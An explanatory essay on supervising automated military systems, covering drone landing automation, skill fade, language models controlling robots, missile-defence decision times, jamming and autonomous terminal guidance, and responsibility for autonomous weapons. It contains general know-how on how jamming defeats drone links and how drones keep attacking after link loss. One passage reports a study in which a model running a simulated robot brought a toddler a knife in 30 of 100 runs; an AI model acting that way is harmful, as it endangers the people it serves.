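Rearming an aircraft has a clear goal but involves difficult handling. Someone has to lift a heavy missile, line it up with a rail and deal with dirt, worn pins and an aircraft parked slightly askew. Launch and recovery also involve a lot of handling. A drone may take off and land by itself, but people still fuel it, inspect it and tow it away. Engineers can sometimes change the surroundings instead of building a more capable machine. For example, small drones can recharge without help if they land on a dock with fixed electrical contacts.

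### Automatic and manual landing

In the 2000s, the US Army chose drones that landed themselves, while the Air Force had pilots land the Predator and Reaper by hand. The pilots did this from a control station beside the runway because the satellite link from the United States added too much delay.

In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, blamed needless crashes on the Air Force's choice to fly Predators manually. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) quotes him as saying the service had lost a third of all the Predators it had ever bought. He attributed a significant fraction of the losses to the pilot or the control station. The figures are unreliable, because news outlets reported his remarks differently and his staff issued corrections.

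An earlier review of accidents, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2005), is consistent with this. Among the military drones it covered, human factors played a part in 21% of accidents for the Shadow, the lowest share, and 68% for the Predator, the highest. But the aircraft differed in much more than how they landed, and for most types mechanical or electrical failure was a bigger cause than human error.

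Conditions in Afghanistan made manual landing harder. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), an officer describes pilots struggling with strong winds at Kandahar and Jalalabad. At home, a pilot facing a crosswind could divert to a runway that pointed into the wind, but in Afghanistan there was often no such runway nearby.

The Army's Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, gives some idea of how reliable automatic landing became. Its maker, General Atomics, counted 20,000 successful automatic launches and recoveries by September 2013, half of them in the previous 15 months, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2013). That is about 8,000 a year. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) lists six Gray Eagle accidents in 2013. Even if all six happened during automatic take-off or landing, the rate would be roughly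 one accident per 1,300 launches and recoveries.

The Gray Eagle's overall record then got worse. The Army had 15 accidents in 2016, one for every 5,108 flight hours, and 12 in 2017, one for about every 6,400. Landing was not the main problem. Of 35 accidents in the most serious class, at least 11 appear to have involved the engine and seven a lost link. Three aircraft flew into mountains, and two ran out of fuel while circling. Comparing the two methods fairly would require accident rates per landing for similar aircraft in similar winds, which these counts don't provide.

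The evidence still favours automatic landing on a prepared runway, and the Air Force has since added it to the Reaper. Automatic landing leaves people to manage the automation, which they can also get wrong. *Human / automation interaction accidents* reviewed automation-induced landing accidents. In many of them, human failings contributed directly to the loss of control of the automation and then of the aircraft.

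### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known explanation of why automation leaves people with difficult jobs comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from airliners. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. Their own mistakes then become a major source of trouble.
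2. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection, and designers may give little thought to helping with them.
3. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.
4. Since the computer does the routine work, the operator stops practising it.
5. A failure usually means that something unusual is wrong. The operator then needs more skill than normal, and has less.

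When low-level tasks are automated, people partly or entirely lose three things. The first is manual skill, especially in judging the timing and size of corrections. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct again. An out-of-practice operator who overshoots may not know whether the plant or their own handling of it is at fault.

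Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Someone who takes over suddenly has had no time to form a picture of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Automation can also hide a failure while it develops. If ice builds up on one wing of a drone, the autopilot compensates, and the flight looks normal on the operator's screen. When the autopilot can no longer compensate, it disconnects, and the operator takes over an aircraft that is already close to crashing. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual trends and to fail obviously.

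A crash near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 happened during one of these leftover tasks. A console controlling a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone locked up, and the pilot transferred control to the console next to it. A lever on the second console had adjusted the camera, but it controlled the engine once that console took over the flying. The lever was in the wrong position, so transferring control cut off the fuel. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for changing consoles and that no instructor was in the control station.

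Following the checklist would have saved that aircraft, but Bainbridge doubted that procedures were enough in general. They cannot cover every event, so organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to all of human factors engineering. It argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability to control, although training, procedures and automation seldom work without people who adapt.

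Bainbridge recommends that a system shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and failure would be unacceptable, the system should not be built. Slower failures leave time for a person to take over, and that person should practise by controlling the process by hand for a short time each shift, or in a simulator. The most successful automation may therefore need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

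The argument applies only where a person is still expected to take over. The operator of a small quadcopter can't balance its motors by hand, but this doesn't matter because nobody expects them to.

### Evidence that unused skills fade

Bainbridge's paper included little measurement to support its argument, but later experiments support parts of it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Manzey and colleagues in 2008, in which people used an automated aid to manage faults in a simulated system. Those who had used the highest level of automation did worse when they had to return to manual control. The researchers recommended a medium level wherever manual skill still matters.

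In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that a drone operator may lose the ability to work out what is happening sooner than the ability to steer.

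A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain some of the drop.

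AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose successors would never have learned the job. In a randomised experiment published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. Among those with the assistant, developers who asked it to explain concepts did much better than those who had it write the code.

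None of these experiments involved drone crews, and they do not show how quickly a crew's skills would fade. But they give an organisation good reason to test its supervisors regularly on manual work, because a long record of uneventful flights does not show whether they can still do it.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Even when automation safely removes a task, the total amount of work may not fall. By about 2012, the US Air Force's large drones were recording more than 1,000 hours of video a day. Watching each day's video once would take at least 125 eight-hour shifts, not counting breaks or second reviews.

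If the Air Force responds to automatic take-off and landing by flying one more Reaper patrol, it needs more than 100 extra analysts and mechanics. The few pilots and sensor operators freed by the automation would need retraining to do either job. The extra patrol may well be worthwhile, but a commander who wanted to reduce staffing would have to limit the number of flights.

Using software to sort the video shifts the work again, because people have to label images to train the software, check what it flags and update it when the enemy changes its camouflage. These people often work far from the aircraft, so a count of people per drone can leave them out.

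### What recent AI can take over

Language models have taken on much of the planning that older software could not do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) evaluated them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, practised each task five times, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. In every navigation episode, all nine models walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package.

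A year earlier, the best language model tested completed 40% of errands with a robot vacuum cleaner, while people completed 95%, according to Jacobs in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but planning a route and acting on it have clearly become much less of an obstacle.

Robots' ability to handle objects has improved less. In the humanoid test, no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Laurente-Ticong adds in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever the robot successfully moved a box to a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish they had been told was fragile, and loading a missile takes at least as much care as handling a dish.

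Robots with specialised training do better. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes robots that learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter after people had guided them through each task hundreds of times by remote control. The research group Epoch AI cautions that most such demonstrations use robots tuned for one task in one setting. It also estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people. A slow robot could still be useful for servicing drones overnight.

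Robots also still struggle in unpredictable settings. In a 24-hour trial in a working Shanghai shop, six humanoid robots from the Chinese company AgiBot completed 1,730 tasks without dropping anything, but two failed the trial. Cotidianul's *Doi roboți au picat testul angajării în China* reports that one met an overfull bin, left its route and walked out of the shop, and that the other could not tell products apart when restocking. Such robots are better suited to a military airfield, where people can keep the layout unchanged, than to a dugout near the front.

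#### A language model as supervisor

The humanoid test used a separate controller to keep the robot balanced, and other experiments show that this was necessary. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let language models control a robot's joints directly. No model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed one every few seconds. When the models controlled a robot arm directly, the best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks.

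The models did much better when they gave high-level instructions to a controller already trained to move the robot. They took the supervisor's place in the outer loops and left the innermost loop to faster software. Adding a language model made the results worse on tasks that the arm's controller could do alone, although the best models came close to matching the controller. The strongest models helped on tasks that the controller could not do alone.

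#### Errors in perception

Recognising what a camera shows is still a weak point for AI models, even in scenes that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

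The test overstates how often models fail at easy questions, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The gap between the two scores matters more to a military buyer, because a tester who shows targeting software each scene only once could conclude that it is much more reliable than it will be when the light or camera angle changes.

A system with good judgement can also act unsafely if it misreads a scene. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when running a simulated robot in the same situations. The models were nearly always safe in writing, but often failed to understand their surroundings when running the robot. One smaller model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures,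 so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

AI can now take over more of a drone crew's planning, while people still do most of the repair and rearming and have to notice when the software misreads a scene. An operator who lets software plan every search will get out of practice at planning, so the manual sessions that Bainbridge recommended would now have to include planning a search as well as flying one.

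## Supervision when time is short or the radio link is lost

Practising manual takeover helps only if the operator has time to take over and a working link to the machine. Armed forces usually justify letting a weapon act without live supervision by saying that the operator will lack the time or the link. Examples are missile defence, where crews have little time, and the war in Ukraine, where links fail.

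### How long a ship's crew has

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until late. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* works out that a radar 30 metres above the water first sees a missile flying at 5 metres when it is 31.8 km away. In ordinary weather the distance in kilometres, with heights in metres, is roughly:

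distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The crew's deadline comes before impact, because their own weapon needs room to work. The Phalanx, an automatic gun on US and allied warships, opens fire at about two miles, or 3.2 km, according to Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*. So the time to spare is:

time to spare = (detection distance − 3.2 km) / missile speed − decision time

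The captain of the destroyer USS Carney, which fought off Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea, said it took 9 to 20 seconds to detect a missile, decide how to respond and check that nobody was on deck, Task & Purpose reported. The table assumes 20 seconds and compares two missiles. One flies at about 1,100 km/h, the speed Tollast (2024) gives for Houthi cruise missiles in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*. The other flies at about 0.8 km a second, like the Russian "Sizzler", which covers its last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds according to RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008).

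| Distance at detection | Slower missile: time until the gun must fire | Time to spare | Faster missile: time until the gun must fire | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.8 km (the horizon) | 94 s | 74 s | 36 s | 16 s |
| 16 km | 42 s | 22 s | 16 s | None |
| 8 km | 16 s | None | 6 s | None |

A crew that spots a single missile at the horizon therefore has time to decide whether to fire, even if the missile is supersonic. The crew runs out of time when it detects a missile late or when several arrive together. At 20 seconds each, a crew could judge four of the slower missiles one by one, but only one of the faster ones. It could also make one decision for the whole salvo, but then nobody would have judged each missile individually.

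In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about a mile away, roughly five seconds from impact. According to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, US ships had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, and it was unclear how this one got so close.

Tank crews have even less time to react. Some tanks carry launchers that destroy incoming rockets. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites an estimate that a launcher with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile is fired from at least 400 metres away. No one could approve or veto a shot in that time, so the crew instead decides whether to switch the launcher on.

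### What the crews of Phalanx, Aegis and Iron Dome decide

Aegis is the US Navy's system for tracking threats and guiding a ship's longer-range missiles. Iron Dome is Israel's defence against rockets. Both, like the Phalanx, have modes that differ in how much they leave for the crew to do.

| System | What the computer does | What the crew sets beforehand | What the crew can do during an attack |
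|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Detects, tracks and assesses threats, and fires in automatic mode | The mode and the range of target speeds | Fire the gun in manual mode, or break off in automatic mode |
| Aegis | Identifies threats, and launches missiles in its most automatic mode | Which functions are automatic, and what a target must do to qualify | Launch in semi-automatic mode, or halt an automatic engagement |
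| Iron Dome | Predicts where a rocket will land and whether it is worth stopping | The mode | Approve or withhold an interceptor, or stop an automatic launch |

According to SIPRI, the Phalanx checks whether an object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its path, and whether its speed is within the set range. Guns of this kind seldom have equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, so an officer who selects automatic mode risks firing on a friendly aircraft that flies fast towards the ship. Air-defence crews in general reduce that risk by entering the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and marking out zones where it is safe to fire.

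Accidents have happened with the Phalanx gun in both automatic and manual mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett malfunctioned during a missile attack, and some of its rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx under manual control shot down a US Navy aircraft that was towing a practice target. Watts and Bode cite a review board's finding that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early.

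In its semi-automatic mode, Aegis identifies threats and alerts the crew, who then fire. The most automatic mode, "Auto-Special", fires at anything that meets the set conditions unless someone halts it, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. SIPRI says the Navy reserves full automation for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. Sailors decide whether to fire at all other targets.

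Accounts conflict on whether Iron Dome's crew or its computer decides to fire. Raviv (2018) writes in *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* that the crew would have under 15 seconds and that an automated system would make the choice while five soldiers monitored it. But in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, an officer who ran a battery near Haifa described approving interceptors personally, sometimes with three to five seconds to decide. SIPRI's explanation that the mode depends on the threat is consistent with both accounts. The officer's account is better evidence of recent practice, but three seconds is only enough time to accept the computer's choice or notice an obvious problem. When an enemy surveillance drone appeared and there was more time, the same officer asked a superior for permission to fire.

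### Why missile defence is a poor model for attacks on people

Armed forces already trust machines to fire, and supporters of autonomous weapons often cite these defences as proof. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, accepts that such defences have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. The reasons they have raised fewer concerns mostly don't apply to the newer weapons.

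Speed and direction are enough to identify a missile, because almost nothing harmless flies at a warship at 1,000 km/h. No such measurement can distinguish a combatant from a civilian, or from a combatant who is trying to surrender. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that automatic targeting began mainly at sea and in the air, which are less complex environments than land. The ship version of the Phalanx can fire at fast boats, but the land version fires only at objects in the air, apparently because a mistake on land is more likely to hurt bystanders.

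Delay is also less harmful in a drone strike than in defending a ship. A ship's crew that waits 30 seconds may be killed by the missile, while a drone operator who waits 30 seconds before attacking someone in a street usually just misses a chance to attack. There are exceptions, such as when a gunman is about to fire on a patrol, but then soldiers are nearby and can shoot.

The comparison is weakest when the target has people in it. When engineers adapted the Phalanx to shoot at small boats and helicopters, they added a camera and a control station so that an operator could identify the target by eye. Aircraft are also hard to identify, as the Vincennes and Patriot shootings showed. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that automation has gradually moved air-defence operators from active control to passive supervision, so the weapons that governments cite as well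 controlled may be under less human control than they appear.

### How jamming cuts a drone off, and how it finishes the attack

A small attack drone in Ukraine usually depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies from closer to the drone than the pilot is. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km away, the pilot's signal reaches the drone 100 times weaker than the noise. The difference grows as the drone approaches a defended target, which is when the pilot most needs to steer.

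Onboard tracking lets a drone keep following its target if the radio link drops in the last seconds of flight. While the link still works, the pilot puts a marker on a vehicle in the video. Software on the drone stores what the vehicle looks like, finds the best match in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link drops a kilometre from the target and the drone is flying at 100 km/h, it flies alone for about 36 seconds, and nobody can call it off if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle. Under the US directive, the drone would still count as semi-autonomous, like a fire-and-forget missile, because a person chose the target.

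Other drones receive a list of target types instead of a particular target. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the directive's update, explains that the drone flies to an area, switches on its sensor and compares each image with a target type, such as Russian tanks, until it finds a match, which it attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) includes an older example, the Israeli Harpy drone, which searches for enemy radars, among systems that can select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger each time. The Harpy can find a radar by its transmissions, whereas a drone searching for tanks has to recognise them from images.

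The same drone can switch in flight from following the pilot's choice of target to selecting its own. Suppose the link is lost and smoke then hides the marked tank. If the software ends the attack, the drone has only followed the pilot's choice, but if it searches its target list and attacks a different tank, it has selected a target. An outside observer could not tell from the explosion which had happened.

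### How much of each Ukraine uses

Drones with guided finishes are clearly in use, but the available figures suggest that they made up a small share of Ukraine's drones in 2024 and 2025. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024. Its industry made nearly two million drones of all kinds that year, so about one in 200 had AI guidance. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for fewer than one in 100 of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Other firms sell similar equipment, so the true share is higher.

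Autonomous guidance is appealing because, by Bondar's estimate, it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate came from people with experience of the drones, not from a controlled trial.

Evidence on drones that choose their own targets is much thinner. Bondar described full autonomy as still an aspiration in early 2025. The Swarmer operations, in which the drones decided when to strike, come closer, but there were at most hundreds of them in a war that uses thousands of drones a day. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) said in June that AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose targets when jamming prevents human control. It gave no numbers, and "choose" could cover a drone that merely keeps tracking a target the pilot chose. It seems that some drones do select their own targets and that the practice is probably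 growing, but that it remained rare compared with piloted attacks up to the end of 2025.

Both armies have also responded to jamming with drones that keep a pilot in control through a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long. The cable carries the video and commands, and radio jammers can't affect it, so the pilot can steer and change their mind until impact. It is heavy, limits the range and can snag or break, so it won't replace radio everywhere. Still, its wide use weakens the claim that autonomy is the only answer to jamming.

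### Undersea vehicles

Undersea vehicles lose radio contact even without enemy interference, because seawater absorbs most radio waves within metres. Sound travels much further, but it carries too little data for live video and moves at only about 1.5 km a second, so a message to a vehicle 50 km away and its reply would take more than a minute. The vehicle can surface or raise an antenna, but this risks revealing it.

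Navies have previously accepted weapons that attack without contact with an operator. From 1979 the US Navy had the Captor mine, a moored torpedo that released itself when it detected a submarine. Because civilians almost never travel underwater, a mistaken attack was less likely to kill them than one on surface shipping. Supervision is becoming a more pressing question as navies buy larger underwater vehicles. In September 2025 Australia announced that it would spend A$1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Sharks, large robot submarines meant for surveillance and strike.

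*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a US Naval Postgraduate School study for the arms maker Raytheon, proposes supervising unmanned vehicles through their orders. Officers write the mission in a form that both people and software can read. Before the vehicle leaves, software checks the orders for contradictions and officers watch a simulation of the mission.

In the study's hardest scenario, an enemy has hidden a transmitter on a hospital ship to make it appear to be a warship. A vehicle that reacts at once attacks the ship with a swarm, which is a war crime. In the better version, a person must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force. The study concludes that human control is possible over long distances and periods, but in this scenario a vehicle that cannot reach anyone must also let a real warship go.

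### Limits, aborts and ways back into control

Limits on area and duration help most when they tighten as contact is lost. A drone might have two hours to search while its pilot is watching, but only 40 seconds to finish an attack after the link drops. That would be enough time to fly the last kilometre to its target, but not to search for a new one. Both kinds of limit are fairly reliable because they don't depend on the drone interpreting its sensor data correctly, although jamming of satellite navigation can cause it to miscalculate its position.

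Target lists are a weaker safeguard. A list that excludes people and cars can prevent some of the worst errors, but a tank still matches the list after its crew has surrendered.

Returning or aborting by default is the safest response to a lost link and suits surveillance drones well. But anyone with a jammer can turn away an attack drone that follows this default. One-way drones also lack the fuel to return, so they would have to disarm themselves or crash somewhere empty. For a ship's gun, holding fire may mean losing the ship. The default should therefore depend on what happens if the weapon does nothing. In most attacks on land, the target would survive until the next drone attacks.

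The remaining remedy is to bring a person back into the decision. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (2021), written for a NATO-accredited air power centre, Cowen and Williams want people to approve actions unless almost no time is left. Like Bainbridge, they also want automation to reveal developing faults before they cause it to fail. For example, a robot boat with seaweed round its propeller should report how much harder its engine is running to hold its position. A drone could report a fading link while the pilot can still choose whether to continue or abort.

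The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by a law professor and a law student, recommends that when a person can intervene, armed forces should actively encourage overrides, because automation bias will make people hesitate. It also recommends penalties for people whose unjustified overrides do harm. These recommendations are in tension, because an officer who fears punishment for a wrong override can avoid it by not overriding at all. Overrides also require a communications link. For an undersea vehicle, a practical approach is to schedule contact, so that after finding a target the vehicle waits and attacks only after its next contact.

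### Whether rivals will force everyone to remove people

Semafor reported in June 2026 that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them had told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". The Lieber Institute article predicts that states will take people out of the loop if their survival depends on it.

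The historical record partly supports this argument. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before getting its crew to safety. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Obeying the rule meant giving up most of a submarine's value, because a submarine that surfaced to give warning lost its main protection. Other restraints lasted, such as the one on poison gas. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War held large stocks of it but did not use them in battle, partly because they feared retaliation and partly because gas offered little advantage.

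The pressure to remove people from a task depends on how much their involvement hinders it. In missile defence, waiting for a person to act can mean losing the ship, and SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air-defence systems by 2017. Similarly, an attack can fail if it still needs a pilot after jamming cuts the radio link. The pressure seems weaker for choosing targets. Ukraine has faced a larger enemy, constant jamming and a threat to its existence, yet the evidence so far suggests that its pilots still choose most targets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition automatically removes people. The pilots' role could still shrink as the software improves and pilots become scarcer.

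The argument is also incomplete because a force that fires faster but misidentifies more targets will hit its own troops, as the Patriot crews did, and waste weapons on decoys. The British official was predicting what rivals will care about. That prediction would justify a change only if there were evidence that rivals had removed people from a particular task and gained by it.

### The commitment on nuclear weapons

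Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which governments have insisted on human control even when time is short. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and after detection and checking, a president might have ten minutes or less to respond. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

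In the usual example, a Soviet false alarm in 1983, computers reported incoming American missiles and rated the data as highly reliable, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not report an attack. He reasoned partly that a real attack would involve far more missiles than the few on the screen, a factor the warning software did not take into account. The Lieber Institute article points out that passing the warning on would have been lawful.

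Both countries gave up little by making the commitment. Each has submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so neither has to launch within minutes, and neither was known to want a machine to make the decision. A ship under missile attack can't wait until after it is hit to respond. The statement also isn't binding, includes no means of checking compliance, and covers the decision to use the weapons but not the software that might be used to detect an attack and warn a president. A leader could order a launch because of a false AI warning and still meet the commitment to human control.

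In December 2024, Congress added a related policy through the defence act for 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The resolution called for human control, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

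## Who is responsible for what a supervised machine does

A leader who launches nuclear weapons because of a false AI warning has still made the decision, and most people would blame that leader. It is harder to assign blame when an officer only switched a weapon on and its software picked the target. Causing a death, deserving blame for it and being guilty of a crime are also different things. A programmer can cause a death without deserving blame, and a careless officer can deserve blame without committing a crime.

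### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Philosophers call the problem the *responsibility gap*. The best-known version for weapons comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The software knew the soldiers were surrendering and had a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. The argument that nobody can fairly take the pilot's place runs roughly as follows:

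1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer, because orders do not determine what a weapon attacks if it really chooses its own targets.
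4. The machine cannot answer, because blame makes sense only for something people could punish, and punishment requires the ability to suffer.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a matter of respect. To kill people without anyone taking responsibility is to treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents with nobody to blame happen in war, but objects to weapons that make this the normal result.

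The third premise is the easiest to attack. Sparrow agrees that a commander is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, because the commander accepted that risk by firing, and he treats the autonomous weapons of 2007 the same way. A responsibility gap arises only when a machine's choices are more than a source of random error. Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an adult to control fully but is too young to blame.

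The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a way to assign responsibility. People blame the adults who send children into battle, whatever the children then do. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty of recruiting and using child soldiers. States could similarly make it an offence to launch a weapon that nobody can adequately control, and the officer who launched it would then be responsible for the launch.

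Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem of assigning responsibility for a while, but that military pressure would eventually end this requirement. Even a pilot who approves every shot may rely on software that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how much blame the pilot should bear.

### Whether the chain of command fills the gap

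Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Armed forces already spread responsibility across the many people who choose a weapon, test it, authorise its use and launch it, and an investigator can examine each decision.

American targeting procedure makes some of these decisions easy to find. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a six-phase cycle. In the second phase, staff confirm that a target is lawful. In the third, they compare weapons and estimate the harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander decides whether that harm would be excessive and approves or rejects the attack.

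An officer could also agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Blaming the officer would then be less unfair, provided the officer had been free to refuse.

The reply does not settle how much blame each person deserves. If ten people each make a small, understandable mistake, each may have done too little wrong to justify a penalty, even though the result is terrible.

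Deaths can already go unpunished when people are in the loop. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a crew and its commanders had watched the wrong car for hours. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The gap in responsibility is therefore a weak reason to ban only autonomous weapons, unless they would make such outcomes more common, which they might because they add more people and software to the chain of decisions.

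### Command responsibility and its awkward fit

International law has a doctrine for superiors who did not commit a crime themselves. Under *command responsibility*, a superior can be guilty because of what subordinates did, if three conditions hold:

1. The superior had effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Formal rank alone does not prove this.
2. The superior knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes or were about to.
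3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them to the proper authorities.

The conditions can be hard to prove even when every subordinate is human. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over murder, rape and pillage by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they found that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it is for a distant commander to investigate troops in another country.

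Command responsibility is hard to apply to machines because it holds commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, which the law does not recognise in a drone. If a drone kills farmers by mistake, it has committed no crime, so the doctrine does not make its commander liable for failing to prevent one. The commander can ground or reprogram the drone afterwards but cannot punish it.

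The other conditions need adapting too. With human subordinates, there are often warning signs, such as earlier abuses or complaints from villagers. The nearest equivalent for a drone is its record of errors. A commander may have full control of a drone until launch and none once the radio link fails.

An officer who launches a drone is more like a gunner than a superior, so a court would first ask whether the officer had committed a crime directly. Deliberately sending the drone to kill civilians would be a crime, but carelessness may not be, because the court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The doctrine of command responsibility fits the officer's own superiors better. If the officer knowingly uses the drone unlawfully, a human subordinate has committed a crime, and a general who ignored it may also be guilty.

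### Using the doctrine to define human control

A US Army lawyer has nevertheless proposed command responsibility as a way to define meaningful human control. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, defines the standard as the control that commanders need to meet their existing duties. An autonomous weapon's design would have to let them do three things:

- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain it to their forces
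- limit at least when and where it operates
- find out why it did something unexpected

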